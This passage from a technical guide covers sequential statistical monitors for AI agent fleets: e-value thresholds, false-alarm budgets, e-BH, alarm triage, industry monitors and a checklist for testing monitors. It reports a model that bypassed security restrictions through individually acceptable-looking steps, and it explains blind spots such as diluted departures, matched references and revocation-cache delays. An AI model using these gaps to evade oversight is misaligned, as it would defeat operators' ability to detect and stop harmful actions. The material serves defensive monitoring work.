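| Average delay in actions, KT estimator | 130 | 235 |

At the 1% level, reviewers might have to clear 125 false alarms for every real one, and they would probably stop reading alarms carefully. A threshold 1,000 times higher removes nearly all of these false alarms. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, this adds only about 91 actions per detection if the departure is known (ln(1,000)/0.0755).

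The table fixes the detection rate at 80%, which may be unreachable in short sessions. If every session had 100 actions and the departure were specified in advance, a normal approximation puts the detection rate above 80% at α = 0.01 but below 25% at α = 0.00001. The KT score would do worse, because it averages 2.6 nats after 100 actions under the departure, and the stricter threshold is 11.5. For short sessions, a finer alphabet or a hard rule for dangerous actions may help more than any choice of α.

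The base rate can also help set the threshold. If the universal code is a fair description of how agents depart, the odds that a session has departed are the prior odds multiplied by the score. In this example the prior odds are about 1 to 10,000, so a score of 100 raises them to 1 to 100, and a score of 100,000 raises them to 10 to 1. Operators rarely know the base rate well, so it makes sense to set the threshold somewhat higher than this calculation implies. If departures were ten times rarer than in the example, as few as 44% of the alarms at the stricter threshold might be correct.

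### Dividing the false-alarm budget among agents

Family-wise control limits the probability of any false alarm in the group. The simplest method divides α among the agents, and the shares need not be equal. If one of 50 agents can change production systems, the operator might give it half of a 1% level. Its threshold then falls from 5,000 to 200, and detection takes about 43 fewer actions when the departure is known. The other 49 agents each have a threshold of 9,800 and need about nine more actions.

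The operator can also average the 50 scores to test whether *any* agent has departed, though this does not identify which one. Ramdas and Wang prove that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, however the e-values depend on each other. They also prove that any other method that treats all the scores alike and works under any dependence gives a result no larger than the average whenever its own result is above one. If one agent's score reaches 5,000, the average is at least 100, so averaging never raises the alarm later than equal shares do.

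A third option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms (counted as zero if there are none). The e-BH procedure sorts the K agents' scores from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the kth score is at least K/(kα). It then flags the top k agents. In the table, four of the 50 agents have scores of 300, 260, 180 and 40, and the other 46 each have a score of 0.5.

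| Method, at the 10% level | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of α | a score of 500 | no alarm |
| Average | an average of 10 | the average is 16.1, so the fleet triggers an alarm |
| e-BH | 500/k for the kth score | flags three agents, since 180 exceeds 167 |

Ramdas and Wang also describe a family-wise rule that flags an agent if every group that includes it has an average score of at least 1/α. In this fleet, the rule would lower the score the top agent needs from 500 to 447, which is still too high for it to reach.

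Gauthier and colleagues tested e-BH on a game with two players and two actions each, which gives four possible deviations to monitor. Two of the deviations were real but weak. At the 20% level, equal shares raises an alarm only when a single score reaches 20, while e-BH can also raise one when two scores reach 10. In all 300 simulated runs, e-BH raised its alarm no later than equal shares did, as the paper's theorem guarantees.

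The scores that go into e-BH must all come from the same moment. A fixed threshold can be applied to an agent's highest score so far, because Ville's inequality covers that peak. But e-BH requires a normal agent's score to have an expected value of at most one, and the expected value of the peak can be far higher. A dashboard that applies e-BH to each agent's highest score therefore loses the guarantee.

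When departures are rare, more than half of the days with alarms can be false alarms, even if the false discovery rate is at most 10% every day. Suppose the operator applies e-BH at the 10% level to each day's 1,000 sessions. In the base-rate example, about 90 days in 100 have no departed session, so any alarm on those days is false. e-BH allows a false alarm on up to 10% of those days, or about nine, compared with about eight true alarms in the same 100 days.

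When sessions keep arriving, there is no fixed group of tests to correct together. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) gives rules that control the false discovery rate for such a stream under any dependence between tests, which is useful because that dependence often can't be known in advance or checked afterwards. Rules of this kind give session j a share of α fixed beforehand and multiply it by one plus the number of earlier alarms. With shares of 1/[j(j + 1)], a 1% level and no earlier alarms, session 1,000 needs a score of about 100 million to raise an alarm. For a busy service where departures are rare, a fixed level per session is more practical.

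*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) monitors permanently running agents by keeping one e-detector, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts score, for each agent and applying a multiple-testing rule to all the scores at each time step. The error bound grows with time because the scores grow under the reference policy. With e-BH at level α, the expected share of alarms that are false is at most α times the expected number of time steps before the operator stops. Setting α to 0.00001 would keep this share to at most 10% for the first 10,000 steps.

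### When dependence matters

Dividing α, averaging and e-BH all work whether or not the agents' actions are related. Multiplying the agents' scores requires more care, and using the combined log of the 50 copies is a form of multiplication. Ramdas and Wang show that products are valid when the e-values are independent, or when each has an expected value of at most one given all the earlier ones.

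Copies that work on the same task can meet this condition, provided each draws its own actions and the reference probabilities take account of everything that copy has seen. Shared randomness breaks it. Suppose two copies use the same random seed and so always take the same first action. A fresh KT score gives each action a probability of 0.25, and the product of the two factors has an expected value of

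0.25² × (1/0.50 + 1/0.30 + 1/0.15 + 1/0.05) = 2

under the reference policy, when it should be at most one. Adding more copies makes it worse. A cache that returns the same model response to several agents would have the same effect. The average of the two factors still has an expected value of one, so an operator who is unsure about shared randomness should average.

### Finding the actions behind an alarm

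The log score is a sum with one term per action, so a reviewer can see which actions contributed most. The table adds two more code runs to the six-action log from the live test. The 5% threshold is a score of 20, or a log score of 3.00 nats.

| Action | Log ratio, nats | Log score so far |
|---|---|---|
| read | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| read | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| run | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| search | −1.10 | −0.88 |
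| run | 1.61 | 0.73 |
| read | −0.34 | 0.40 |
| run | 1.83 | 2.23 |
| run | 2.05 | 4.28 |

The four code runs add 6.41 nats and the other actions subtract 2.13, so the reviewer should examine the code runs. The first run adds less than half as much as the fourth only because the predictor had not yet learned to expect runs, and it may matter just as much. The reviewer should therefore look at every action of the same kind, not only those with the largest terms. In a monitor with restarts, the starting point with the highest score gives a rough estimate of when the departure began.

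When a departure is weak, no single action stands out. If the agent follows the running departure for only 10% of its actions, a code run adds 0.18 nats to the score, even if the monitor was built to detect that exact departure. The reviewer then has to add up the terms by symbol, or by symbol and context, and may find only that code runs make up 6% of several thousand actions instead of 5%.

The eight actions in the table could come from an agent that keeps rerunning an unreliable test or from one sending private files to an outside server. Both agents have departed from the reference policy, and they get the same score because their actions are recorded as the same symbols. An alarm is therefore evidence of a departure but not of harm. Hafez and colleagues make a similar point about pipelines of language models. A pipeline may still give an acceptable answer after it changes, and it may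 be doing the wrong task even if nothing has changed.

Before reading the agent's actions closely, the reviewer should rule out a fault in the monitor. A new log format, a renamed tool or an unannounced model update can produce large log ratios in thousands of sessions at once. After that, the reviewer needs the original log entries, because the encoding left out their arguments and results.

### Choosing a response

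Pausing an agent is more disruptive than reviewing its session, so it should require more evidence. Ville's inequality holds for every threshold at once, so one score can trigger both. In the base-rate example, the operator could send a session to a reviewer at a score of 1,000 and pause the agent at 100,000. On average, this would cause at most one unnecessary review a day and one unnecessary pause every 100 days. If the departure is known, the pause comes about 61 actions after the review begins.

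The monitor can also update the score when the agent proposes an action, before any tool carries it out, so that a pause blocks the action that triggered it. A monitor that reads logs afterwards adds no waiting time for the agent, but it can only prevent later actions.

If a reviewer clears an alarm, the operator can reset the score to one and keep the same threshold. The new score again has a probability of at most α of ever triggering a false alarm, so the probability of two false alarms in a row is at most α², or one in 10,000 when α is 1%. If reviewers clear two alarms in a row from the same agent, the reference policy is probably wrong and needs a reviewed refresh, since raising the threshold would only postpone the next alarm.

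### What organisations use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around security restrictions, in one case through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused access and built the monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

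This monitor judges what the actions are leading to and, as described, does not compare their frequencies with a baseline. OpenAI does not specify whether a language model makes this judgement, though the task suits one. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. The replays are an imperfect test because the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour. OpenAI reports no false-alarm rate, but says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

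A departure test might have missed these incidents, depending on its reference. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, so a reference learned from their logs would have given the new model's persistence a low probability. A frozen copy of the new model would have been just as persistent, so using it as the reference would have given the same actions a high probability.

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes an opt-in service that first picks out unusual sessions with statistical and small machine-learning models. A slower, reasoning-based analysis of the flagged sessions then produces a verdict with an explanation in ordinary language, which suggests that it uses a language model. A further layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The service requires logs that include prompts and responses. It runs outside the agent's process,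 so it does not delay the agent. Google Cloud states no guarantee about false alarms or detection.

When departures are rare, it is sensible to filter sessions before the judge reads them. Suppose there are 1,000 sessions a day, and a filter flags 1% of normal sessions and 80% of departed ones. The judge then clears 95% of the normal sessions it reads and confirms 90% of the departed ones. The judge reads about ten sessions a day instead of 1,000, and people see about 0.5 false alarms a day instead of ten. But the combined detection rate is only 72%, because the filter misses 20% of the departed sessions and the judge misses 10% of the rest. A universal-code test could serve as the filter, and its false-alarm level would then limit the judge's workload.

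*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs and alarms. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires on 17 October 2026 unless a new version replaces it. The draft relies on statistical baselines and rules for known attack patterns, and does not call for a language-model judge.

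Each AEBA monitor keeps a rolling baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a long-term baseline of 90 days. A large gap between them is a warning sign. Comparing them would help with the slow departure described earlier, in which the share of code runs rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. After 90 days, the long-term baseline is about 4.5 points behind the agent's current behavior, while the 24-hour baseline nearly matches it. But if the 90-day window also rolls forward, it will eventually absorb the whole change.

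An AEBA monitor gives each event a deviation score from 0 to 1, based on the rate of events, the mix of categories, the choice of tool and the behaviour of similar agents. Each implementer chooses the weights, so a score of 0.9 has no fixed false-alarm rate, and the draft doesn't claim one. The per-event scores also don't accumulate as a likelihood ratio does, so the monitor can detect a departure made of individually ordinary actions only if it changes the event rates or matches a rule.

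Other parts of the draft would be useful to any monitor. Every event carries a signature, a sequence number and a hash of the previous event, so reviewers can detect missing or altered entries. Signed deployment records help them tell a planned update from an unexplained change. When an operator confirms that an agent is misbehaving, a registry revokes its identity and those of any agents it created. But services may rely on a stored copy of the revocation list for up to 24 hours in critical uses and seven days in others. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day could therefore take another 1,000 before a critical service refuses it.

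### Checking a proposed monitor

A buyer or reviewer can put any proposed monitor through five checks, listed here in the order that finds cheap mistakes first.

1. **Fixed encoding.** The developer should be able to show a dated version of the alphabet, rules, reference policy, predictor and threshold from before the test. A simple check is to encode the first 100 actions of a log, then encode the full log. If any of the first 100 symbols change, the encoding uses later actions.

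2. **Valid score.** The predictor's probabilities for the possible next actions should add up to at most one at every step. The developer should also simulate 10,000 logs from the reference policy and count how many ever reach a score of 100. The expected number is at most 100, and more than about 130 points to an error, such as a predictor that uses hindsight. This tests the calculation, but not whether the reference policy describes the real agent.

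3. **Replay on benign logs.** These must be logs that played no part in building the reference, and they should include unusual but legitimate sessions. *E-valuator*, which sets its threshold from the highest score in each successful run, gives the minimum number of such runs as ln δ/ln(1 − α), where δ is the accepted chance that the threshold is too low. With δ at 5%, a 1% level needs 299 runs. The same number of normal sessions without an alarm would support a claimed false-alarm rate of 1%. A rate of 0.00001 would need about 300,000 sessions, or 300 days of the service in the base-rate example. At such strict levels the operator has to rely on the proof, but a log score that climbs steadily on benign logs reveals a wrong reference long before it causes an alarm.

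4. **Seeded departures of several kinds.** The test should include changed frequencies, a repeated loop, a changed argument within a familiar tool, a missing step and a departure diluted among normal actions. Some should begin after a long normal period. It is better to change the agent's prompt, model or tools than to edit its log, since random edits proved much easier to detect than real failures in the experiments on agent runs. Someone other than the developer should choose at least one of the departures.

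5. **Measured delay.** The count should start at the first departed action and include the runs in which no alarm came. An average over detected runs alone can make a monitor look fast because it misses everything difficult. The developer should therefore report the share of departures detected within 100 actions, 1,000 actions and so on. If a monitor catches every departure in the running example, its average delay at α = 0.00001 cannot be below about 152 actions, so a claim of 60 means that something is wrong with the test or the threshold.

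The delay also has to be short enough for the kind of harm involved. At the stricter level, the KT monitor needs about 235 actions to detect the running departure, and the agent runs code about 35 times in that period instead of the usual 12. That may be acceptable if each run only wastes computing time. If a single run could destroy a database, the operator needs a permission check on the command that runs code, however short the monitor's average delay is.
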